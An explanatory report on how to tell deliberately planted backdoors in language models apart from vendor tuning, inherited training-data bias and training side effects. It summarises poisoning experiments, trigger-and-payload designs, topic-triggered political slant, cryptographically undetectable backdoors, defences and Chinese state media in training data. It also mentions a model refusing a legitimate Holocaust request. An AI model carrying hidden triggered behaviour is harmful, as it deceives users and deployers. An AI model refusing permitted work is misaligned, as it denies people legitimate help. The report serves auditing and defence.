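# Telling planted backdoors apart from vendor tuning and bias inherited from training data

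## What a backdoor is, and what else makes a model change with the topic

A language model learns patterns from a large body of text and then produces text in reply to a prompt. Topic-conditional behaviour is a systematic change in its output when the prompt mentions a certain subject, group, person or customer. The model may refuse to discuss one country's history, praise one company's products, or write weaker code for one kind of client. One possible cause is a backdoor, the security researchers' term for behaviour that somebody deliberately put in the model and hid. The same pattern can have other causes, and the answers a user gets by questioning the model often fit several of them.

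*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) measured a pattern of this kind in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. The study compared the models' answers to 1,817 multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions, with and without a short biography of the user before each question. Claude 3 Opus got significantly fewer questions right when the biography described a highly educated person from Iran, while GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed practically no difference between countries at that level of education. Claude also refused almost 11 percent of questions when the biography described a less educated, non-native speaker of English, against 3.6 percent with no biography. For less educated users from Iran or Russia, it declined certain topics, including nuclear power and anatomy.

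### Four histories for one observation

If we know nothing about how the company trained the model, at least four training histories could explain the lower score for the Iranian biography.

If a model answers users from Iran differently, the cause could be a planted backdoor, meaning that someone involved in the training secretly added examples in which those users get wrong answers. It could also be vendor tuning, which is behaviour the developer chose for commercial, safety or legal reasons. For example, a company worried about sanctions might train its model to withhold some information from people in Iran. A third possibility is inherited bias, a skew that the model picked up from its training text and the developer didn't intend. The difference could also be a side effect of training for another purpose, such as teaching the model not to mislead people who seem unlikely to follow a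 technical answer.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues lean towards inherited bias and side effects of training as explanations. Prejudice against non-native speakers is common in human writing, so a model can learn it there. They also suspect training on human ratings. Raters who know little about a subject tend to prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, so a model trained on their ratings may learn to give less accurate answers to users who seem less educated. Their results contain no evidence of sabotage or a company policy, but the experiment recorded only the models' answers, not their training, so it could not have ruled out either one. A set of training examples also has the same effect on a model whether someone assembled them maliciously or carelessly.

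### How a model is made, and where each history can enter

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, divides model development into stages. Developers first collect and filter text, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, they run the model through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Each pass adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly parts of the network affect one another. The result is the base model, which has broad knowledge but no consistent way of answering.

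Most inherited bias enters during pretraining, because that is when the model sees most of its text. Developers can also shape the model at this point by choosing what to filter out. Outsiders can influence it through data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples to change what a model learns. For example, some datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy a domain on the list and replace the site's content (NIST, the US standards agency, 2025). In the experiments of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 malicious documents, few enough for one person to write, planted a backdoor in models of every size from 600 million to 13 billion weights. For the largest models, those documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the training text. A hundred documents were not enough. The planted behaviour was crude (a "denial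 of service", which makes the model useless when the cue appears), and the models were small by present standards.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, often according to human ratings. Most vendor tuning happens at this stage. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) divides the resulting refusals into two kinds. "Global censorship" covers requests that nearly every model refuses, such as instructions for making explosives. "Local censorship" covers refusals that are peculiar to one model and follow its owner's policies or ideology. The paper's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that avoids political questions about China that other models answer. Attackers can also exploit post-training. NIST points out that developers often collect the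 example answers and ratings from many people, any of whom may submit poisoned data.

Side effects also arise mainly in post-training, and they can look like something planted. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, an assistant whose training data the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has published in full. One dataset of about 11,000 prompts teaches the model to contradict users who are wrong. About 250 of those prompts have the form "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", paired with a reply that he didn't. The trained model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, because it had picked up on the form of the question. To check the cause, the researchers trained models with fewer of these examples, or with added examples of true inventions, and the false denials became rarer.

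Another 220 of the roughly 940,000 prompts in Tülu 3's training data teach the model that Ai2 made it, and it sometimes says that Ai2 made other companies' models too. This behaviour depends on the topic and makes the vendor look good, but nobody at the vendor wanted it. Murray and colleagues found similar unintended behaviour in commercial models, whose training data they could not inspect. For instance, GPT-5.1 refused a legitimate request about the Holocaust.

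A side effect of training can also be much worse than anything in the training examples. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes produces bad behaviour in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. Twenty percent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked what to do about boredom on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the question was about a fishing trip instead. The researchers had planted the poisonous recipes, but not the bad advice about boredom. They add that such examples could get into real training data by accident or through data poisoning, and that standard tests may miss the misalignment in both cases.

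Users seldom interact with a model directly. The company that hosts it runs it alongside other software, which may include filters that block certain questions or answers. The company also usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. A business that builds its own product on the model can write its own system prompt. Vendors can apply or remove tuning at this level quickly because it requires no retraining. Someone with access could also add a line to the system prompt without approval.

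An auditor can remove this layer if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights and run them. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a study by the security company CrowdStrike, tested DeepSeek-R1 this way so that no filter on DeepSeek's own service could affect the results. Naseh and colleagues likewise found R1's political refusals in the downloaded model and not only in the online chatbot. Such results show that the behaviour is in the weights, but they don't rule out any of the four histories.

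One firm may pretrain a model, another fine-tune it and a third sell the product. NIST warns that attackers can exploit this by offering ready-made models that contain a backdoor, which may survive the next firm's fine-tuning and safety training. The company selling the product may therefore not have caused the behaviour. Outsiders usually have little evidence of who did, because most developers of advanced models publish few details of how they make them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

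### Trigger, payload and the working definition

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a backdoor simple enough to follow from end to end. Khilar fine-tunes a small model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, though, the words "Quartz ledger:" come before the question, and the answer agrees with whatever the user suggested. After training, the model answers Lima when a user suggests Quito, unless the user types "Quartz ledger:" first, in which case it answers Quito.

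The phrase is the trigger, the feature of the input that switches the behaviour on. The agreement with a wrong suggestion is the payload, what the model does once the trigger is present. A working backdoor produces its payload on nearly every prompt that contains the trigger and doesn't change the model's accuracy on other prompts, so ordinary use doesn't reveal it. Blind testing is also unlikely to find the trigger, because Khilar's model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words and pieces of words), and "Quartz ledger:", at four tokens, is one of roughly 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible sequences of that length.

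A trigger can be something other than a fixed string. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) surveys earlier work going back to a hidden "Trojan" in a neural network in 2013. The triggers it covers include some split into small pieces across a conversation, and one that is the act of fine-tuning the model. Most important here, a topic can be a trigger. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack in which poisoned examples teach a model to produce negative text whenever the prompt is about a chosen political figure, however the user words it.

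A topic trigger is easier for an auditor to guess than a phrase like "Quartz ledger:", because trying the names of countries, religions and ethnic minorities is an obvious test. The payload may be much harder to see, since it can be a change in how often the model does something, which an auditor can't detect from a single answer. In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time with no trigger word, and 27.2 percent of the time when the system prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet.

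Trigger and payload describe only what a model does. The Tülu 3 model has both, in a sense: a form of question, and a false denial. Microsoft made a similar point in February 2026, when it released research on detecting backdoors: malicious activity and benign failures alike can produce "backdoor"-like behaviour. Calling all of it a backdoor would leave no word for the cases in which somebody did it. The working definition is therefore narrower. A backdoor is a triggered behaviour that someone put into a model on purpose and hid from those who rely on it. (Rival definitions exist, and some cases change sides under them.)

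If the definition didn't require purpose, it would include every bias with a recognisable cue. It would also include every refusal that a company announces in its usage policy if it didn't require concealment. The definition applies regardless of who the person responsible works for, so a vendor that secretly trained its model to serve certain customers badly would have built a backdoor into its own product.

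### Five questions for every case

To sort a case, one has to know more than what the model did:

- Who caused the behaviour?
- Did they mean to?
- Did they disclose it?
- Who can switch it on?
- Whom does it serve, and whom does it harm?

A developer can easily cause a change in a model's behavior without intending it. Developers also disclose changes to different degrees. A company may publish a rule, or it may publish nothing while every user who asks the question sees the model refuse. Only a change that the company conceals and no user could notice is plainly hidden.

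The question of who can switch the behaviour on comes from *ConfGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting backdoors, which distinguishes secret phrases from common words as triggers. With a secret phrase, the attacker decides when the payload appears, and the victim is the company that provides the model. With common words, ordinary users set off the payload without knowing it, and it misleads them. Nearly all topic triggers are of this second kind. Whom the behaviour serves may suggest a motive, but a motive is weak evidence that anyone acted on it. For example, Tülu 3 tends to credit Ai2 with other firms' models, which would look like self-promotion to anyone who had not seen the data.

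The questions have mixed answers for the Iranian biography, but on present evidence it is not a backdoor. Anthropic trained Claude 3 Opus, and there is no sign that it intended the result, which outside researchers reported. Anyone can trigger the behaviour by telling the model similar things about themselves, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues worry about "memory" features, which can carry personal details from one conversation into the next. The behaviour doesn't visibly benefit anyone, and it harms people who often can't easily check the answers.

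### Why the answer matters to someone deploying a model

When a hospital or a software firm finds that its model gives worse answers about one group, the right response depends on what caused the behaviour. If an attacker planted it, there may be other triggers, and everything else from the same source becomes suspect. Repair may also fail. According to AI News, a trade publication, backdoored models often resist further safety training, and the main recourse when Microsoft's scanner flags a model is to discard it.

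It would be odd to throw the model away over a side effect when the vendor can look for the examples responsible and remove or balance them, as Murray and colleagues did. They also found that a suitable system prompt can suppress some of these behaviours in the meantime. With vendor tuning, the customer can ask for the policy, negotiate, or buy elsewhere. If the weights are open, the customer can also try to get round the tuning, which Naseh and colleagues managed for about 98 percent of their censored prompts. With inherited bias, switching vendors may not help, since a competitor's model has probably learned from much the same internet and may share the skew.

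Reporting a fault to the supplier is also very different from alleging that someone sabotaged the model, which is a serious charge to base on a difference in error rates.

Users get the same bad code or the same refusal whatever its origin, and a firm can take some precautions before anyone has worked out that origin. NIST advises treating models as untrusted components and designing applications so that a bad output can do little damage. A firm can also test the model with prompts that include the names of its own customers and their countries.

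## Bias planted in experiments, and why the data cannot show who put it there

When researchers plant a bias themselves, they know which training examples carry it and why, so laboratory experiments are a natural place to learn what a deliberate topic bias looks like from the outside. An auditor could then look for the same signs in a model whose history is unknown, but a bias nobody planted may also show them.

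### Slant planted on purpose

In most earlier research on backdoors, the attacker is an outsider who slips a few examples into someone else's training data. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, from February 2026, the attacker is the company that builds the model, controls all its training and releases it for download. The researchers ran more than 1,000 evaluations, mostly on Llama-2-7b-chat, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights. They tried to slant answers about abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI, either for or against the subject.

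The experiments used two kinds of trigger. A semantic trigger depends on the prompt's meaning, so any question about Biden sets off the bias. With a syntactic trigger, the question must also contain a particular word, such as "truck" or "honestly".

A second language model, GPT-5-nano, graded the answers for negativity, and the researchers rescaled its grades to run from 0 to 1. The untouched model scored 0.13 on each topic. The most effective method, which uses a semantic trigger, raised the average to 0.37 in one variant and 0.48 in another. The methods with syntactic triggers reached only about 0.2. Plain fine-tuning on slanted answers, also with a semantic trigger, barely changed the score until every training example was poisoned. The score then rose to 0.44 for Biden and 0.58 for OpenAI, but only to 0.24 for abortion. A version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights gave similar results.

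A customer who ran the usual tests on these models would have noticed little difference. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the unmodified model scored 0.46. The most effective method left that score unchanged, and most of the others lowered it by less than 0.05.

That method is virtual prompt injection, which Yan and colleagues had developed earlier. It teaches a model to answer as if every prompt on the topic came with a hidden instruction. It may have outperformed the other methods partly because its training answers came from GPT-4, while those for plain fine-tuning came from Llama 2 itself. The general idea appeared even earlier in *Spinning Language Models* (2021), which warned of "propaganda-as-a-service" from what it called "spinned" models.

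Attempts to plant a favourable slant had little effect. The best score was 0.10, against 0.13 for the untouched model, on a scale where zero means "no negativity". The researchers suggest that Llama 2 was already positive about these subjects, which left little room for improvement. They also found that the model assigned lower probabilities to the favourable training answers than to the hostile ones, which would make the favourable answers harder to learn. But the scale may hide part of the effect, because a mildly friendly answer and one that reads like an advertisement can get almost the same score.

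A comparison between two brands avoids this problem, and it shows that favour can be planted too. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with a trace of planted comments that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They then checked whether the model found a sentence favouring the first brand more probable than the same sentence with the names swapped.

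The largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, preferred the promoted brand 52.5 percent of the time when trained without planted text, and 71.5 percent when planted text made up a thousandth of its training data. Post-training, which contained no planted text, removed most of that difference, leaving the figure at 54.0 percent, against 51.3 percent for the version trained without planted text. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect. Planted favour therefore clearly reaches the base model, but it is doubtful how much of it users of a large assistant would encounter. The test also measured probabilities, not the advice a model would write.

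### What the defences cost

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* also tested two ways of removing a slant without knowing the trigger. One of them, CROW, retrains the suspect model so that its internal activity changes more smoothly from layer to layer, on the theory that triggers disrupt this smoothness. CROW removed most of the slant that plain fine-tuning had planted, but the model's MMLU score fell from 0.46 to about 0.32. Against virtual prompt injection, CROW left the answers about as negative as before, and the MMLU score still fell, to 0.40 or 0.33 depending on the variant. In some cases where the planted slant was favourable, CROW left the model more hostile to the subject than it had been originally.

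The other defence, CleanGen, worked much better. It runs a second, trusted model alongside the suspect one and replaces words to which the suspect model assigns a far higher probability than the trusted one does. Negativity returned to 0.13 or 0.14 on average, and the MMLU score didn't drop. CleanGen requires keeping two models in memory instead of one.

CleanGen's reliance on a trusted model is a larger problem for an auditor. In this experiment, the trusted model was the same Llama 2 before anyone tampered with it. Someone with such a copy can measure the bias directly by comparing the two models. If the bias entered in pretraining, there is no earlier copy without it, and the auditor has to borrow another company's model, which has biases of its own. CleanGen would then pull the suspect model towards the borrowed one, whichever of the two was biased and whether or not anyone had planted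 anything.

### Planted patterns and natural ones

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) generalize this difficulty in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They study image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes such as "cat" and "dog". In a typical attack, someone adds a small red square to one percent of the training pictures and labels them all "dog". The trained classifier then labels any picture with a red square "dog". Defenders usually look for the altered pictures as outliers in otherwise natural data. Khaddaj and colleagues propose treating the red square as the same kind of feature as whiskers or grass.

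Two demonstrations support the view that the data cannot show whether a bias was planted. In one, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Every altered picture was still correctly labelled "cat", but the trained classifier became more likely to answer "cat" when a hat was added to a picture of something else. The other demonstration involved no tampering with the training data. A classifier trained on the ordinary ImageNet photographs tends to answer "tennis ball" when a tennis ball is added to a picture. Other researchers had found that antlers have the same effect for "deer" in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. An attacker can use the tennis ball or the antlers just as if they had been planted.

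From this they conclude that nobody can tell planted examples from natural features without assuming something about the natural data or the attack. They argue this from examples and do not prove it (the paper's proofs concern a detector, described below), but the argument is hard to refute. A photographer who likes cats in hats could have collected the same hat pictures, and a program that takes only the pictures as input has to give the same verdict either way.

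Existing defences work against many attacks because, according to Khaddaj and colleagues, those attacks happen to satisfy the defences' assumptions. Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster inside the network. Others assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples never help the model with clean ones. An attacker who knows the assumption can violate it, and the hats, for instance, violate the assumption of a small trigger. Still other defences assume that every feature the model needs appears in more examples than an attacker could plant. Real data often violate this assumption, because models learn a good deal from rare cases.

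Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define strength by counting. Take a feature, such as a red square, and let g(k) be the model's average output on pictures with that feature when exactly k of its training pictures had it. The output here is a measure of how firmly the model gives the answer in the label. The strength of the feature at k is the difference that one more such picture makes:

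s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A rare dog breed is a strong feature because adding one training picture of it greatly affects how well the model recognises that breed, whereas adding one more picture with grass in it has almost no effect. The assumption is that the trigger, measured at a fixed fraction of its examples, is stronger by some margin than any other feature with the same number of examples.

There is good reason to believe this of a successful attack. g(0) is small because the trigger does nothing without poisoned pictures, and g is large once all of them are included because the trigger then works, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, and a defender would have no reason to worry about the planted one first.

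To build the detector, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and used the results to estimate how much each training picture affects the model's answer on every other picture. They then searched for groups of pictures that strongly reinforce one another and deleted the tenth of the training set that appeared in such groups most often. Across eight attacks, the deletion raised accuracy on pictures with the trigger from between 11 and 76 percent to between 83 and 85 percent, and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about one to three points.

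In one of the eight, the assumption failed at first. Five percent of the pictures were poisoned, and adding more of them to a random half of the data no longer changed the output, so the trigger's strength, as defined, was about zero. The trigger stood out only after the researchers switched to smaller random subsets, with 30 percent of the pictures.

As a repair, this is impressive. As evidence against anybody, it is weak. In three of the attacks only 1.5 percent of the pictures were poisoned, so when the researchers deleted ten percent, at least 85 of every 100 deleted pictures were innocent. Every dataset also has a strongest feature, including datasets that no attacker ever touched. The detector finds the examples with the most influence on one another, and it is the assumption that turns them into "planted" ones. (Nobody could train a large language model 100,000 times either, so the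 method would need a much cheaper approximation before it could serve the cases in this report.)

### Two identical training sets

Two hypothetical companies each have a training set of a million documents, and the two sets happen to be identical, word for word. In each set, 400 documents mention a certain brand of coffee machine, and all 400 praise it. At the first company, a saboteur wrote those documents and secretly added them. The second company collected them from a forum for people who love the machine. An auditor receives one of the sets without being told which company sent it, and has to say whether somebody planted the praise.

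Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer. Call the contents of the set E. In terms of odds, the rule is:

P(planted | E) / P(collected | E) = [P(E | planted) / P(E | collected)] × [P(planted) / P(collected)]

The last fraction is the prior odds, what the auditor believed before reading anything. The middle fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under the two histories. Both companies hold the same documents, so the auditor was certain to read them whichever company sent them. Both probabilities are therefore 1, their ratio is 1, and reading the documents leaves the odds unchanged. The odds stay even if a coin toss decided which company would send its set, and stay at 1 to 19 if only one parcel in twenty comes from the first company.

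Questioning the models doesn't help. If both companies train in the same way, their models can differ only through random choices made during training, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however many questions about coffee machines the auditor asks either one.

A real auditor has at most one set, not two identical ones, and must judge how probable it would be under each history, so the ratio will seldom be exactly 1. Suppose the 400 reviews share an odd phrase. The auditor guesses that 30 percent of planted campaigns would show this repetition, but only 1 percent of genuine forums. The ratio is then 30, and odds of 1 to 19 become 30 to 19, or a probability of 61 percent. But perhaps the manufacturer used the phrase in an advertisement and the fans picked it up. If 15 percent of genuine forums would show the repetition, the ratio is 2 and the probability is below 10 percent. The two calculations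 differ only in their assumption about natural data, and Khaddaj and colleagues say nobody can do without an assumption of this kind.

Graf and colleagues incidentally measured something close to a real likelihood ratio. They ran web pages through the filters that the makers of one open training set use to remove poor text. Of the pages with planted comments whose text was successfully extracted, 5.5 percent passed, compared with 7.2 percent when the original comments were in place. Taken at face value, these figures give a likelihood ratio of 0.76 for a page that passes, which would lower odds of 1 to 19 to about 1 to 25. The researchers didn't consider the difference significant. The filters check whether a page is well-formed English of decent quality, so a page with a planted opinion can pass.

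The argument about identical sets applies only to evidence inside the data and the model. Other evidence, such as an invoice for 400 reviews, a log that shows one employee adding them on a single night, or a colleague's testimony, can have a likelihood ratio far from 1. Motive can also matter, since an auditor who learns that the saboteur at the first company owned shares in the coffee-machine maker may reasonably start from different odds. Most questions of origin therefore have to be settled with evidence from outside the model, if they can be settled at all.

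### Triggers that nobody planted

The tennis ball might seem a curiosity of image classifiers. If natural triggers were very rare, the prior odds would favour planting whenever an auditor found one. The research on natural backdoors, trigger-like weaknesses that arise in ordinary training, suggests that they are common. (Despite the name, they fall outside the working definition of a backdoor.)

*EX-RAY* (2021) described distinguishing injected backdoors from triggers that occur naturally in clean models as an open problem. In one example, a scanning tool reconstructed a trigger from a clean bird classifier. The trigger made the classifier report a junco, and it turned out to show a junco's eyes and beak. *EX-RAY* describes such triggers as inevitable because classes differ, and argues that a model's creators should not be blamed for them. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep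 Learning Models* (2022) reported natural counterparts for most known kinds of injected backdoor. One natural trigger changed only about a fifth as many pixels as the injected patch it resembled.

*Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, June 2026) extended this to models that read and write computer code. The researchers examined six models on four tasks: finding defects, searching for code, summarising it and repairing it. They took normally trained models and applied a tool that reconstructs attackers' triggers, covering 44 combinations of model, task and target. They found natural triggers in every task. In one search, for "Read credentials from file", they renamed a variable from "path" to "filename", an ordinary name that a programmer could choose without thinking. This raised a piece of code with a secret key written openly into it from sixth to second place in the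 results.

The strength of these triggers varied widely between models. In defect detection, they reversed the verdict in an average of 68 percent of cases for UniXcoder, but only 6 percent for CodeT5. For the larger models StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, which the researchers tested only on summaries, the averages were 5 and 7 percent. Backdoors that the researchers injected for comparison reached nearly 100 percent in defect detection.

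Chen and colleagues attribute the natural triggers to skewed data. For each word in the code, they measured how often it occurs with the target, such as the word "file" in the code's description. They called a word biased if its association was more than three standard deviations above the average for all words. Every reconstructed trigger they checked contained at least one biased word. They then removed words from the triggers one at a time. Without "filename", one search trigger lifted the code only to the top 41 percent of the results on average, compared with the top 31 percent before. Removing the unbiased words made little difference.

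Changing the training procedure had little effect either. The researchers retrained one model, CodeBERT, while varying seven settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, and the trigger still worked in about 40 percent of cases. Triggers also carried over between models, best when the models had been fine-tuned on the same data. A trigger found in a small imitation of GPT-3.5 worked on GPT-3.5 itself 12 percent of the time.

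This is good evidence that skewed data is one cause, as the researchers also say, but it has gaps. Removing a word from the trigger shows that the model relies on that word. Showing that the skew created this reliance would require balancing the data and training again, as Murray and colleagues did with Tülu 3. The retraining experiment also used defect detection, while the word counts came from search and summaries. Biased words alone worked only slightly better than random ones, so the skew needs something else to become a trigger. Some triggers are hardly natural in the everyday sense. One that made CodeBERT overlook a defect is a string of five words, one of which never occurs in that task's training data.

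The comparison with injected backdoors looks more useful to an auditor. In CodeBERT's deeper layers, inputs with an injected trigger drifted away from normal inputs and formed their own cluster, while inputs with a natural trigger stayed mixed with the normal ones. In the last layer, the average shift was 7.8 for injected triggers and 2.8 for natural ones. A trigger that works almost every time and forms its own cluster should therefore be more likely to have been planted.

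The absence of a cluster doesn't rule out a planted backdoor. Chen and colleagues injected two published attacks that use fixed strings, and an attacker who expects a search for clusters can design an attack that leaves none. The slants planted in Llama 2 were also far from total, with negativity scores around 0.4 or 0.5 out of 1. A weak, diffuse effect is almost as consistent with a planted opinion about a politician as with a natural skew. Ordinary fine-tuning can also produce triggers by accident, which will be relevant when this report discusses the insecure code DeepSeek-R1 writes.

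The word "natural" also rests on an assumption. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder themselves on data they took to be clean, but they only downloaded StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder. It is reasonable to presume that nobody planted anything in those models, but the measurements do not establish it.

### Weaknesses that need a secret key

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a weakness that only someone with a secret key can use, whereas anyone can exploit the word "filename" or set off the slant about Biden by asking about him. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a program that approves or rejects loans, and the firm keeps a secret key. With the key, the firm can get any rejected application approved by changing a few insignificant digits in the requested amount. It could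 sell this as a service. Without the key, the bank sees a program that performs exactly as ordered.

The researchers give two constructions, each with its own guarantee. One adds to any classifier a hidden check for a digital signature, which anyone can verify but only the key's owner can create. Inputs with a valid signature get whatever answer the owner wants. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the altered program and the original differ, so testing won't reveal the backdoor. Seeing other people's signed inputs doesn't help in making a new one. But the researchers did not try to hide the signature check itself, and someone who studied the program's internals might find it.

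The other construction applies to simple networks with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is drawn at random. The dishonest firm uses the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even if the bank examines every weight and every training example, no efficient test can tell the network from an honest one. The proof relies on mathematical problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. The key is easier to steal than in the first construction because it is added to the input, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can use it on all the others.

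Neither result shows that someone could hide a political slant in a large language model in this way. The proofs concern classifiers, and the stronger one concerns very small networks that receive little of the training a language model gets. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept, but it rules out a general method that certifies any model as free of backdoors by inspecting it. A clean scan makes a planted backdoor less likely only to the extent that the scanner would have detected that kind of backdoor.

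The secret key could also help an auditor. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a mechanism for checking signatures, so an auditor who found one in a loan program could be nearly certain that somebody had built it, but would not know who. The criterion is much less useful for topic triggers, because ordinary users set off nearly all of them. The slant about Biden that the Waterloo team planted on purpose needs no key, and neither would the same slant learned from hostile news coverage.

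Goldwasser and colleagues focus mainly on protections that don't require detecting the backdoor. One is to add random noise to each input, which can disable a trigger if the trigger changes the input by a small enough amount. Another is to have the firm prove that it carried out the agreed training correctly, including that its random numbers were really random. They regard this as feasible in principle when the firm only supplies computing power. When the firm also supplies the expertise and chooses the data and methods, they consider the problem much harder and leave it open. Most companies that buy a language model today have this second kind of arrangement.

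## Chinese state media in training data

Commercial chatbots tend to speak more favourably of China's political leaders when asked in Chinese than when asked the same question in English. There is no sign that anyone planted this difference. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the Chinese government's control of the press, which shapes the Chinese-language web text that developers collect to train their models.

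Chinese state media in training data is the best-documented case of inherited political bias. Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model without the state's text, which would be the obvious test, so the researchers ran six smaller studies instead. They accept that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together.

### State text on the Chinese-language web

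The researchers started with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call these articles "state-coordinated media". They then looked for the same wording in CulturaX, an open training dataset with about 189 million Chinese documents. CulturaX derives from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. Two documents counted as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences that human readers would generally suspect copying.

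About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, between 3.28 and 23.98 percent matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate. The matches outnumber pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to one, though this compares documents containing copied wording with pages from a single site. When the researchers also counted documents that share wording with Wikipedia, the ratio was 12 to one.

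Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The wording had spread to other sites, so a developer who blocked the official ones would have kept most of the matching documents. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counted only pages on state outlets' own sites, which made up 0.2 percent of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2, another open dataset.

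OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the companies' models had memorised phrases from state-coordinated media. They took the 1,000 20-word phrases most typical of that media, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it produced something very close to the other ten. The five models did so for between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, at least as often as for typical phrases from the rest of CulturaX. Guessing is an unlikely explanation, even though official language is formulaic, because the researchers estimated that the state's phrases were harder to predict than the ordinary ones.

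These two descriptive studies make it very likely that the models were trained on Chinese state media text, but they don't show that this training changed any of the models' answers.

### Training a model on the scripts

To test the effect, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model originally trained on very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news articles, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length, and a third on general Chinese web text from CulturaX, excluding the documents identified earlier as matches. Every version then received the same post-training in English and answered 144 questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer of a Llama 2 without the additional Chinese pretraining.

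After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer to questions in Chinese almost 80 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no change. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said it was, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles said China is a democratic country.

This study is a true experiment because the researchers controlled what each model was trained on. Scripted articles had a stronger effect than unscripted news, even though both came from state-controlled media and covered similar events, so the effect can't come simply from training on Chinese news.

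General web text also made the answers more favourable, though less so. Training on any Chinese text may have this effect on a model with little ability in the language. Or perhaps the rest of the Chinese web is also slanted, since removing copies of official articles doesn't restore the criticism that censors deleted. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

The experiment also doesn't establish how much of the slant in a commercial model comes from state media. Text used late in training probably affects a model more, and Llama 2 was trained on the scripted articles after everything else. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but they present it only as evidence of a plausible mechanism.

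### The same question in two languages

In the Llama experiment, the effect was strongest for questions in Chinese. If commercial models had learned from the same kind of text, their answers should also differ by language. To test this, the researchers put 70 questions about China and 191 about other subjects to GPT-3.5, in both Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that each pair was in one language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer without knowing which prompt had produced it. They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 percent of the time for other subjects, which is close to chance.

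With a language model as judge, the figure for China was 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet, 88.2 percent for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 percent for GPT-4o. The pattern also appeared with real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear preference of this kind for Britain or the United States.

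The researchers chose the language of each prompt, so this part is also experimental, and it shows that the language changes the answer. Attributing that change to state media is an inference, because nobody varied GPT-3.5's training data. People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, regardless of what their newspapers print. A company's post-training may also work differently in the two languages.

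The last of the six studies is purely correlational. It covers 37 other countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its language, so one government's media policy can dominate the text in that language. The researchers asked four models about each country's politics in its own language and in English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index. The less free the press, the more often the local-language answer was more favourable to those in power than the English one. They found the same pattern when they replaced English with Spanish or Chinese, but not when they asked about the United States or China instead of the country itself.

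Countries without a free press also differ from others in ways that could affect what people write online. But this study makes it harder to attribute the Chinese result to something peculiar to China. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports the same pattern in a newer model, GPT-5.5, across 38 countries.

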